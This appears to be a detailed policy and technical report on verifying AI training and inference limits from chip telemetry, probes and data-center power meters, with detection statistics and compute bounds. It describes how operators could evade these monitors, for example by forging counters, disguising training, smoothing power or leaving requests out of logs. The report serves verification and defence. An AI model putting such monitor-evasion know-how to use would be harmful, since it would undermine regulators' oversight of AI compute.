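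Inspectors can also test the monitor by running known training jobs. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, and the one that failed because of the idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of it, so a single test run would have exposed the problem. But when the recordings used to set the threshold included training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed the disguised run. A test run has to resemble the training an operator would try to hide, so a verifier still needs examples of disguised training, which the signature check was supposed to make unnecessary.

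### Who controls the sensor

On current chips, a verifier cannot be sure that the counter readings are genuine. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and even the H100 has no tamper-evident log. Nvidia offers a "confidential computing" mode that protects data on the chip, but researchers have broken it at low cost, and the company says advanced physical attacks are outside its scope.

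Rahman and Tajdari assume three hardware protections. The monitoring program reads the counters through a path the operator cannot alter, a key built into the hardware signs the readings so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier, and the chip checks that the monitoring program is genuine. Until chips have all three, the 98.2% accuracy applies only to operators who do not tamper with the counters. The method could still be useful to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are running, because the company, not the customer, controls the host computer.

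A separate meter can check whether the counters are accurate. In Rahman and Tajdari's test with a smart plug, the computer's total draw rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the chip's counter recorded during ordinary work, so the counter was accurate on a machine that had not been tampered with. The plug also measured power drawn outside the chip, which the counters missed. With some disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

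Monfared and colleagues give the chip timed puzzles instead of reading its counters. The verifier sends fresh random matrices, the chip multiplies them and returns a short code computed from the answer, and the verifier checks both the answer and how long it took. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late. This can indicate how heavily a chip is in use even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host. It does not distinguish training from inference, and the puzzles themselves use computing time and power.

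A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids the problem of forged counters, but somebody has to install and guard it. Kimpson's test assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously in person. Operators may also object that a probe could expose their models, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used similar physical signals to recover a neural network's design and parameters. If 38,000 readings a second are enough to recognise training, an agreement could limit probes to that rate, which might reduce the exposure.

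### From one chip to a data center

The counter method works well on new Nvidia chip models if its examples are varied enough. When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier with data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. A classifier built with data from a single consumer chip was often right less than half the time on data center chips. The evidence for probes comes from one type of chip, the H200 NVL, a card with its own power cable. Many large clusters use modules that draw power through the circuit board, so they have no cable for a probe to clamp around.

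All three studies used Nvidia hardware. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Huawei makes many of those used in China, so an international agreement would need the same tests on their chips too.

The experiments were also much smaller than the runs that rules are meant to catch. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters on a single machine with up to eight chips, while a leading developer may use tens of thousands of chips. Researchers lack labelled recordings from runs of that size. A 2026 forum post, *open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical*, suggests that publicly funded projects could supply them, starting with the Swiss supercomputer Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. These recordings would show researchers what large honest runs look like, but not what a hostile operator would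 do.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large project. Scher and Thiergart thought that making enough sensors could take many months or a couple of years, based on their estimate of a few million high-performance AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI's more recent count is 20.2 million.

A verifier could monitor a random sample instead. If a tenth of the chips at a site were training, a sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99% of the time, whether the site had 10,000 chips or 100,000. This works only if the operator cannot predict which chips the verifier will choose, so inspectors would have to be able to move the probes without notice.

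Even a perfect classifier would be less useful if the distinction between training and inference stopped mattering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could happen, because models can now become more capable by using more computation during inference, and a rule aimed only at training would miss that gain.

Access is the more immediate obstacle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that realistic agreements will rarely let a verifier place sensors this close to the chips, so their paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examines what a meter for the whole data center could detect.

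## Detecting training from a building's power meter

Training can stand out even in a building's total load because the thousands of chips in a large run work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together.

### Why the whole building's load pulses

In a large run, each chip calculates gradients from its own share of the data. The chips then combine their gradients over the network so every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can start the next step until all have finished. Chips draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and much less while they wait. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds.

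These drops add up because they happen at the same time. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s falling together from 700 watts to about 100 would cut a site's load by 67 MW, including losses in their power supplies. If the chips' power use rose and fell at different moments, most of the changes would cancel out. The combined swing grows in proportion to the number of chips when they are synchronised, but only with the square root of that number when they are independent. For 10,000 chips that each swing by 600 watts, the total swing would be 6 MW if they were synchronised and roughly 60 kW if they were independent.

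This rhythm is weakest on a single chip, because it has no others to wait for. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a model on one A100, each training step changed the chip's 370-watt draw by only about 0.4%.

A service that answers users' questions usually runs many copies of a model on separate groups of chips, with no common clock, and each copy handles requests as they arrive. The serving software also adds new requests and drops finished ones after every token, so the amount of work in a step keeps changing. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not produce electrical patterns like those of training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests only that inference may synchronise fewer servers and so cause smaller swings. This weaker claim is safer, because some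 kinds of inference do run in step.

### Evidence from real sites

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. The power swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), and the group warns that swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites. The companies have little reason to exaggerate, since according to *EasyRider*, some new data centers have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can bring to the grid.

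*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) gives the frequency of training steps as 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one step every 1 to 10 seconds, so "once a second" is the fast end of the range.

Grid operators treat the swings as a present danger. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert about computing loads at its most serious level. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the alert followed significant oscillations and sudden disconnections. Between phases of training, a large data center's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments and then climb back just as fast, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

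The closest real case to a verifier's task comes from Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. In July 2025, after one of its transmission lines went out of service, the power on a neighbouring line seemed to start swinging by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. Operators at first suspected grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW. Its load had swung the same way before the outage, and the outage had only shifted the swings onto one line.

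The researchers then reviewed about a year of the data center's records. Its load pulsed at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and never did so again. A 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared nearly a year later, but the most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, or once every five seconds. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues did not identify what work caused any of them. From outside the site, the utility could detect a strong, steady rhythm but could not establish that the data center was training a model.

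### Following a drifting rhythm

Training makes power use rise and fall at a frequency that drifts, so the simplest detection method, looking for a peak at one frequency over the whole recording, fails. Each training step finishes only when the slowest chip does, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. To follow this drift, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for passive sonar, which detects ships and submarines by their sounds.

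The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame, it calculates a spectrum, which shows how strongly the load varies at each frequency. It keeps only the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 narrow bands.

It then divides each band's strength by the median strength in that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A band of typical strength scores 0, and a band 20 times as strong scores 3. Because each frame has its own median, a general increase in the load's variation does not look like a rhythm.

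Finally, the software looks for the best path through the 36 frames, choosing one band in each. A path earns the score of every band it passes through, and loses a point for each band it moves up or down between frames:

V = (sum of the scores along the path − number of bands moved) ÷ number of frames

If a run slows down and its strong band, worth 3 points, shifts by one band, a path that follows it loses one point but keeps the 3 points in that frame and later ones. In a recording without a rhythm, strong bands appear in random places, and a path that follows them loses most of the points it gains. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the software does not have to try them all. The best path to any band must extend the best path to some band in the previous frame, so the software can work forward one frame at a time.

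Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. They tested the detector on 200 simulated recordings of a site where one large training run used 90% of the computing power, and 200 where inference used that 90% instead. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the other 10% in both.

The tracker caught every training run when the rhythm drifted modestly, and its detection rate fell to 96% only at the largest drift tested. A test that looked for a peak at a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. An idealised test, built with exact knowledge of how both kinds of recording were generated, caught every run, so five minutes of data contained enough information to detect training, at least in the simulation.

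The false-alarm rate is known less precisely than the detection rate. The threshold wrongly flagged two of the 200 innocent recordings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so even a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, and a verifier would have to combine many windows before acting.

The three researchers tested methods of disguising training. The most effective one escaped detection in 13% of simulated day-long runs, but in a small-scale experiment it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

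### The slowest meter that works

The chip probes needed tens of thousands of readings a second. For a whole building, two may be enough, provided that each reading averages the load over a short enough window. If a swing has frequency f and the window lasts T seconds, the share of it that survives the averaging is:

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

The table applies this to a rhythm of exactly 1 Hz.

| Averaging window | Share of the swing that survives | What remains of a 10 MW swing |
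|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 9.8 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 6.4 MW |
| 1 second | 0% | Nothing |
| 15 minutes | 0% | Nothing |

A one-second window always contains one complete cycle and a 15-minute window contains 900, so the highs and lows cancel wherever the window begins. A real rhythm will not be exactly 1 Hz, so the cancellation will be slightly imperfect, but near 1 Hz at most about 1/(900π), or 0.035%, of the swing remains. For the 10 MW swing, that is at most 3.5 kW. An ordinary smart meter that reports every 15 minutes also takes at most one reading in the five minutes that the tracker uses, so no software can recover the rhythm from its records.

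The simulations match the formula. With two or more readings a second, the tracker caught nearly all runs (94% at two readings a second). It caught only 32% at one reading a second, and did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

Two readings a second is a slightly optimistic minimum. A meter can correctly show only rhythms slower than half its reading rate, or 1 Hz in this case. Faster rhythms appear at a false, lower frequency, so a 1.3 Hz rhythm would look like 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still follow such a rhythm, because it needs only a steady line somewhere in its range. But many instruments filter out fast rhythms to avoid false frequencies, and a meter that does this would need about 3.4 readings a second.

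False frequencies matter to anyone trying to work out what caused a rhythm in power use. In October 2024 the Texas grid operator detected power swings at a large cryptocurrency mine. Chatterjee and colleagues report that an instrument giving 30 readings a second showed 25 MW swings at 7.5 Hz, while a faster recorder at the same place showed that the swings were really 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

Many facility meters report once a second or less often, so they would miss most training. Utilities already own faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current on the transmission grid and typically report 30 to 120 times a second. Operators have used them for two decades to monitor oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz, and the tracker's whole range lies within those limits. In *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, written for the US Department of Energy,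 Jenkins (2026) says that these units excel at detecting slow oscillations from large data centers. Dominion's year of records came from a system of these units.

Utilities may install more high-resolution meters for reasons unrelated to AI rules. In *Large Load Disturbance Events*, ESIG, a group of grid specialists, recommends high-resolution metering at each large facility, not just on the lines that feed it. If utilities adopt this, they will have suitable data for the largest sites before any verifier asks for it.

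### Other loads with a steady rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm, whatever is causing it. To find out how much this matters, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that were not training: a program that carried out every part of a training step and then threw the result away, a program that calculated gradients without updating a model, a non-AI calculation with a similar cycle, a power-management loop, and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals.

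They gave recordings of these loads to three classifiers that used more features than the tracker. All three had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference, but each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each of the five loads as training.

A program that performs the computations of training but discards the result produces the same power trace as real training, so any method that uses only the trace, however good its software, must flag both equally often. A chip probe that recognises the parameter update would not help either, because the program performs the update before discarding it. The other loads matter more in practice, because an innocent operator is unlikely to run such a program.

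Power management is one source of rhythms in power draw that don't indicate training. On the A100, the researchers found a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power controls and appeared whenever the load varied. At a large site, each chip's controls should work independently. With 10,000 chips, the training rhythm would grow 10,000-fold and the combined rhythm of the controls only about 100-fold, so the controls' rhythm should blend into the background noise. Nobody has checked this with a facility meter.

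Batch inference is a more serious worry because lawful work could trigger a false alarm. AI companies routinely run a model over thousands of test questions at once, and some services dedicate a pool of servers to reading prompts. In both cases, many chips may repeatedly run forward passes together and then exchange data, much as they do in training.

The tracker would also flag lawful training, such as fine-tuning or small runs that a rule permits, because it detects the rhythm of training and does not measure how much computation a run uses. A run does not have to dominate the site's power use to be detected. One simulated training load accounted for only half of the metered power, and all three classifiers caught it every time.

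Gravitational-wave detectors have a similar problem because they pick up steady hums from their own equipment. Astronomers keep a catalogue of known hums and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could compile such a list for each site, but would need access to the site's equipment and would be less able to detect training at the listed frequencies.

### What a field test would need

Every recording used to measure the tracker's detection and false-alarm rates was simulated. To simulate AI training, Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studied how data centers would affect the grid. In that model, the training cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The chips spend 55% to 80% of each cycle at high power, then their draw drops by about 30%. Ko and Zhu took these figures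 from published measurements, but say that measurements from the newest generation of data centers are not public.

The model's 30% drop in power may be too large or too small. It seems cautious next to the 80% drop that one H100 can show. But the Dominion site's swings were only 10% to 15% of its rated load, though outsiders don't know how much of the site was taking part. Those swings usually repeated at 0.2 Hz, which is below the range that the tracker searches. If such swings are not smooth waves, they can leave weaker traces at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, which the tracker might find. A verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

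The inference recordings have less support. Ko and Zhu left inference out because they considered it intermittent and small, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a model from the way serving software works, but did not check it against measured power. They deliberately made inference noisy by treating the whole site as one service, although fluctuations from many separate services would partly cancel. But the noise in their model is random by design, and real inference with even a modest regular cycle could push the false alarm rate far above 1%. The detection rate is therefore probably more reliable than the false alarm rate.

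A field test would need a meter on the electricity supply to a working site with many chips, and the operator's logs of which jobs ran when. It should also record the chips' own power draw at the same time, to show how much of the rhythm remains after the current passes through power supplies and transformers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan a study with real multi-chip training but do not yet have the hardware.

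The test would have to include long periods without training but with plenty of batch inference. A month contains about 8,600 five-minute windows. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, about 86 of these would be false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about a fifth if they do not come in clusters. A verifier would also want recordings like these from each new site to set its threshold. Before using them, the verifier would have to be sure that the operator was not training during the recording, as with the signature check at the chip.

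Researchers could start more cheaply with Dominion's archive, without installing anything. If the data center's owner disclosed what it was running during the 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 Hz periods, researchers could check whether it was training a model in each.

### Equipment that smooths the load

Utilities want to eliminate these swings because long transmission lines and power-station turbine shafts have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up an oscillation. Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty generating unit in Florida caused power oscillations of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the unit went out of service.

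Several grid companies have therefore proposed limits on how quickly a load can change, which Chatterjee and colleagues list. The Texas operator's draft would forbid a load from changing repeatedly by more than 10 MW within five seconds. At 667 watts a chip, about 15,000 H100s in step would reach that limit. Alberta's proposal is far stricter. It would allow a change of 16 kW per tenth of a second, so a load that rises and falls once a second could vary by only 80 kW. Such limits would affect the largest training sites, which AI rules are most concerned with.

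Operators can comply in two main ways. They can install batteries or similar storage, which charges while the chips wait and discharges while they calculate, or they can use software or a chip setting that keeps the chips' power from falling so far between calculations. Choukse and colleagues simulated such a chip setting on readings from their real training job and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%.

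Smoothing a rack's power draw, whether through its power supply or through software, weakens the signal at the facility meter even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. With the power supply that *EasyRider* describes, an 80% drop in the chips' power becomes a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software has already removed the training pulses from a large cluster's load. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another software method that the company could quickly test on real training jobs.

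If a site uses storage, the verifier can put the meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still pulses. Metering the storage itself would also work, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. However, Choukse and colleagues think the best place for storage is inside each rack, and a verifier would then need meters much closer to the chips, which requires more access.

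Moving the meter does not help when the chips draw steadier power. The tracker may still work if the smoothing is incomplete. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that it detected every simulated run when extra work partly filled the dips in power. Choukse and colleagues report that the built-in smoothing on Nvidia's GB200 still lets a chip's power vary by at least 20% of its rated maximum. If software removes the rhythm completely, a verifier would have to rely on measurements at the chip.

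A verifier therefore has to know what power smoothing a site uses before choosing where to put the meter. The local utility may not know. According to E&E News, NERC found that data center operators typically do not give grid operators the technical data that control rooms need.

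## Estimating how much was computed, and whether inference was permitted

A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 7 to 9 GWh if its H100s sustain 40% of their peak speed. But a verifier who reads 8 GWh off a meter can't conclude that the site performed 10^25 operations, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies widely.

### From energy to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, split a chip's power into two parts:

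P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations the chip performs per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws even when it is not calculating. Suppose a chip performs 300 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each. The arithmetic takes 300 watts, and with 80 watts of overhead the chip draws 380. A chip that performs half as many operations at 2 picojoules each also draws 380 watts. A meter records only the total power P, so its readings can't distinguish the two chips.

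The number format has the largest effect on r. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in five formats and found that energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5.

Energy use also depends on the data, because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip between 0 and 1, and some numbers flip more bits than others. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews that experiment, the chip also ran about 4% slower on random values than on fixed ones. Each operation on random values therefore took about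 74% more energy. Kimpson and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, 88%.

Voltage is the third influence. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that a chip raises its voltage as its clock speeds up, and that the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The fastest clock speeds therefore draw disproportionate power. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they assumed a factor of 1.5. *GreenLLM* (2025) varied an A100's clock while the chip served a language model at a fixed rate. Energy use was lowest at intermediate speeds, because the overhead runs for longer at very slow speeds and the voltage is high at very fast ones.

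In the A100 tests, which left out the effect of voltage, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, so one kilowatt-hour could correspond to between 1.8×10^17 and 4.6×10^18 operations.

The range is much narrower when an operator is open about the work. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU and found that power rose roughly linearly with the rate of operations. A linear fit predicted power with an average error of around 10%, which fell to around 1% with a separate fit for each number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together).

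A verifier has to estimate speed from power rather than power from speed, which magnifies the error. On the A100, each percentage point of peak speed added about 4.5 watts, so an error of 30 watts shifts the estimated speed by almost seven points. With large batches, the chips in the study ran at only 28% to 44% of their peak speed. When a chip processed one example at a time, it ran at under 1.3% of its peak speed but drew about 60% as much power as it did with batches of 128.

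Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which widens the gap between the operations they perform and those that count under the law. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5×10^25. The European Commission lets developers exclude these repeated calculations from their totals, so a run could lawfully count as below the notification threshold even if its chips performed more operations than that.

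### The most that could go unnoticed

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared computation a site could do before its energy use became inconsistent with its declaration. They assumed that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work ran, which the verifier must check by other means.

Two limits apply. One is energy. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, including the most expensive plausible version of the declared work with the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have gone to undeclared work. The other is capacity, because undeclared work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is whichever limit is smaller:

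energy limit = (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

capacity limit = operations the machine could perform in the remaining time

Suppose a machine can perform 1,000 operations in a day. Declared operations take 2 to 3 joules each, undeclared ones take at least 2, and the day's overhead is between 100 and 200 joules. If the operator declares 400 operations, those operations and the overhead could use as much as 400 × 3 + 200 = 1,400 joules or as little as 400 × 2 + 100 = 900. The 500-joule difference is enough for 250 undeclared operations at 2 joules each. The machine could perform 600 more operations that day, so energy is the tighter limit and the bound is 250 undeclared operations, or 0.25 of the machine's capacity.

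| Declared operations | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 600 | 0.25 |
| 633 | 367 | 367 | 0.37 |
| 900 | 500 | 100 | 0.10 |

The energy limit rises with declared work because more work means more uncertainty about its energy use. The capacity limit falls as declared work increases. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet. Beyond that point the meter adds nothing, because a verifier who knew only the machine's capacity would reach the same bound.

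### What the A100 results mean for a threshold

On the A100, the worst-case bound was 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The bound can exceed capacity because Kimpson and colleagues measured capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit ones. The worst case occurred when declared work used 42% of capacity. That is an ordinary level, since language model training usually runs at 20% to 60% of the chips' peak speed, according to a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

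The bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once. Using the speeds the chip reached in tests, instead of its published peaks, would lower the bound to 0.91. However, Kimpson and colleagues did run undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while keeping the energy within what the declared work could explain. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

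If the verifier can re-run the declared work on trusted hardware and measure its energy, the bound falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the chip was never in its coldest idle state.

The table applies these figures to a site with 10,000 A100s. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would need 37 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European notification threshold.

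| What the verifier has | Undeclared work, as a share of capacity | Shortest time to reach 10^25 undeclared operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared work's number format | Up to 1.16 | 32 days |
| The same, in the demonstration | At least 0.41 | 90 days |
| Also a re-run of the declared work | Up to 0.34 | 109 days |
| Also both assumptions about undeclared work and idle chips | Up to 0.059 | 21 months |

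At 1.16, power readings could not rule out an undeclared run at the threshold on this site, even over five weeks. At 0.41, the demonstrated figure, a regulator should not treat a plausible electricity bill as proof of compliance over three months or more. At 0.059, the meter would be very useful, because a violation at this site would take most of two years, and a larger site that could finish sooner would be easier to find.

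But no verifier can reach 0.059 today, because the re-run helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the re-run leaves the bound at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2% to 3%, but with chips from different manufacturers the bound might be about 0.54. The most important assumption is the one about undeclared work, which is a guess about what a dishonest operator would do.

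A more modest and more defensible assumption is that an operator secretly training a leading model would probably use 16-bit numbers, because training such a model in 8-bit integers is not currently practical. That assumption alone would lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66.

The figures come from A100s on one cluster, measured with the chips' own energy counters instead of a separate meter. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to a whole site, so the table's 10,000-chip example is only a rough guide. A building meter would probably give a less precise estimate. AI chips account for 50% to 70% of a data center's power, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), so a building that used 10 MWh might have used 5 to 7 MWh on its chips. A verifier could narrow that range by metering the cooling and other equipment separately.

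### Counting chip-hours instead

A verifier could more easily use the meter to supply the chip-hours for compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests metering the power supply to each server and counting only the hours its chips were running. The verifier then multiplies those chip-hours by the highest speed the chips could plausibly sustain and compares the result with the declared number of operations.

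This avoids the problem of energy per operation, but the verifier still has to assume a speed. Chips usually run at 20% to 60% of their peak speed, so a million H100-hours would produce between 0.7×10^24 and 2.1×10^24 FLOP. The threshold for the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lies within that range. If the verifier assumed 60%, an honest operator whose chips managed 20% could account for only a third of the assumed operations and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues propose reducing such false alarms by assuming the best efficiency that developers actually achieve and helping slower operators reach it.

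### When inference is unauthorized

A rule may also forbid some kinds of inference. A company might break such a rule by serving customers in a country under an arms embargo, running a stolen copy of a model, releasing a model before it has passed a required safety test, or producing more output than its licence allows. Classifiers at the chip can usually distinguish inference from training, but in most of these cases the inference itself is ordinary, and it is unlawful because of who is using the model, for what purpose, or who owns it.

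Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured inference energy on H100 and H200 chips using prompts made of random, meaningless tokens. They varied the model, the phase of work, the number of requests handled together, and the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Two requests that match on all of these should use almost the same energy, whether they come from a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

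*Energon* (2025) recorded power traces of several language models running on Nvidia's A40 chip and found that the traces differed with model size. A trace might therefore show that an operator has replaced an approved model with a much larger one. It could not show that a model was stolen, because a stolen copy performs the same calculations as the original.

| Possible violation | Does power data help? | Other evidence needed |
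|---|---|---|
| Running a site that should be idle | Yes | An inspection to find out what ran |
| Producing more output than a cap allows | Only if the excess is large | Records of tokens produced |
| Replacing the approved model | Sometimes | Re-running a sample of requests |
| Serving a barred customer | No | Contracts, payments and account records |
| Using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose | No | Records of requests, or testimony from staff |
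| Running a stolen model | No | Proof of where the model came from |

An idle site is the easiest case. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, idle A100s drew 63 to 96 watts, depending partly on how recently they had been working, while an A100 can draw 370 watts when training. Ten thousand of them would draw at most about 1 MW when idle and 3.7 MW when training. Small amounts of work could still be hidden by the normal variation in idle power. With no declared work, the A100 figures give a bound of 0.26, or about 0.05 if any undeclared work uses as much energy as the two AI workloads. Requiring chips to be switched off, rather than just unused, would remove most of this uncertainty.

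A cap on output is harder to check because the energy per token varies widely. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small language model on 16 long prompts at a time. Lengthening each answer from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the energy used to read the prompt was spread over more tokens.

Suppose a licence capped this service at a billion tokens a day. If its chips used 1 MWh in a day, they might have produced half the cap or five times the cap. If they used 10 MWh, they must have produced nearly five times the cap, if not more, or done other work that the operator had not declared, and either would justify an inspection.

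A verifier who knew less about the service would need an even larger excess. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an H100 used 43 to 47 times as much energy per token when it handled one request at a time as when it handled 64 together. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that storing a large model's parameters in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saved roughly another 30%. A verifier could narrow the range of possible energy per token by having the operator declare the model, its number format and the typical number of simultaneous requests, then measuring under those conditions.

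Software records can provide some information that power data cannot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes logging every request and answer, and the exact model version. A separate, isolated server re-runs a random sample on a trusted copy of the model and flags logged answers that differ suspiciously from its own. The method is meant to catch someone smuggling a model's parameters out through its answers, but it could also show that the approved model produced those answers. The log would identify barred customers only if it also recorded reliable account details.

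An operator could still leave forbidden requests out of the log. Power data could help detect this by showing that the chips used more energy than the logged requests could explain. The uncertainty would hide a few unlogged requests but might not hide a large unlogged service.

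## Setting the alarm threshold and following up a flag

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate of how many exist. Two of them are secretly training models that a rule forbids. The verifier's detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will very probably flag both violators, but it will also flag about 13 innocent sites, so a verifier who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 87% of the flagged sites.

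### Why most flags can be false

About 15.2 flags are expected, of which 1.98 are true, so precision is 13%. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the expected number of false flags falls to 1.3 and precision rises to 60%.

The detection rate affects precision less than the false-alarm rate does. A detector that caught only half of all violations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would still have a precision of 43%. Rahman and Tajdari's chip-counter classifier, which has a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, would flag about 40 innocent sites along with the two violators here. Its precision would fall from the reported 97.4% to below 5%.

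A flag is much less likely to be a real hidden site when a utility searches its customer list. The table assumes ten hidden sites among 300,000 business customers and a 99% detection rate throughout.

| Search | False-alarm rate | False flags | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,325 data centers, 2 violators | 1% | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,325 data centers, 2 violators | 0.1% | 1.3 | 2 | 60% |
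| 300,000 customers, 10 violators | 1% | 3,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 customers, 10 violators | 0.1% | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 300,000 customers, 10 violators | 0.001% | 3 | 10 | 77% |

Sacramento's shortest lists wrongly flagged at most 0.04% of households. At that rate, the customer search would still produce 120 false flags for ten real ones.

A verifier can also limit the share of false flags directly, using a method called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The verifier first gives each customer a p-value, which measures how unusual the customer would be if innocent:

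p = (1 + number of known-innocent cases that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of known-innocent cases)

The verifier then ranks the customers from smallest to largest p-value. To keep the expected share of flags that are false below 10%, the verifier finds the last customer whose p-value is no more than 10% × rank ÷ number of customers, and flags that customer and everyone with a smaller p-value. For this to work with p-values calculated from innocent recordings, the recorded innocent cases and the innocent customers in the search must be statistically interchangeable (*The Randomized BH Procedure*, 2026).

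Small p-values require many innocent cases, because with n of them the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Flagging ten customers out of 300,000 takes p-values of about 1 in 300,000, and so about 300,000 innocent cases. Flagging two data centers out of 1,325 takes about 6,600 innocent cases, five times the number of data centers in the example. The verifier could take several recordings at each site, but these would not be fully independent.

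### Testing the same site many times

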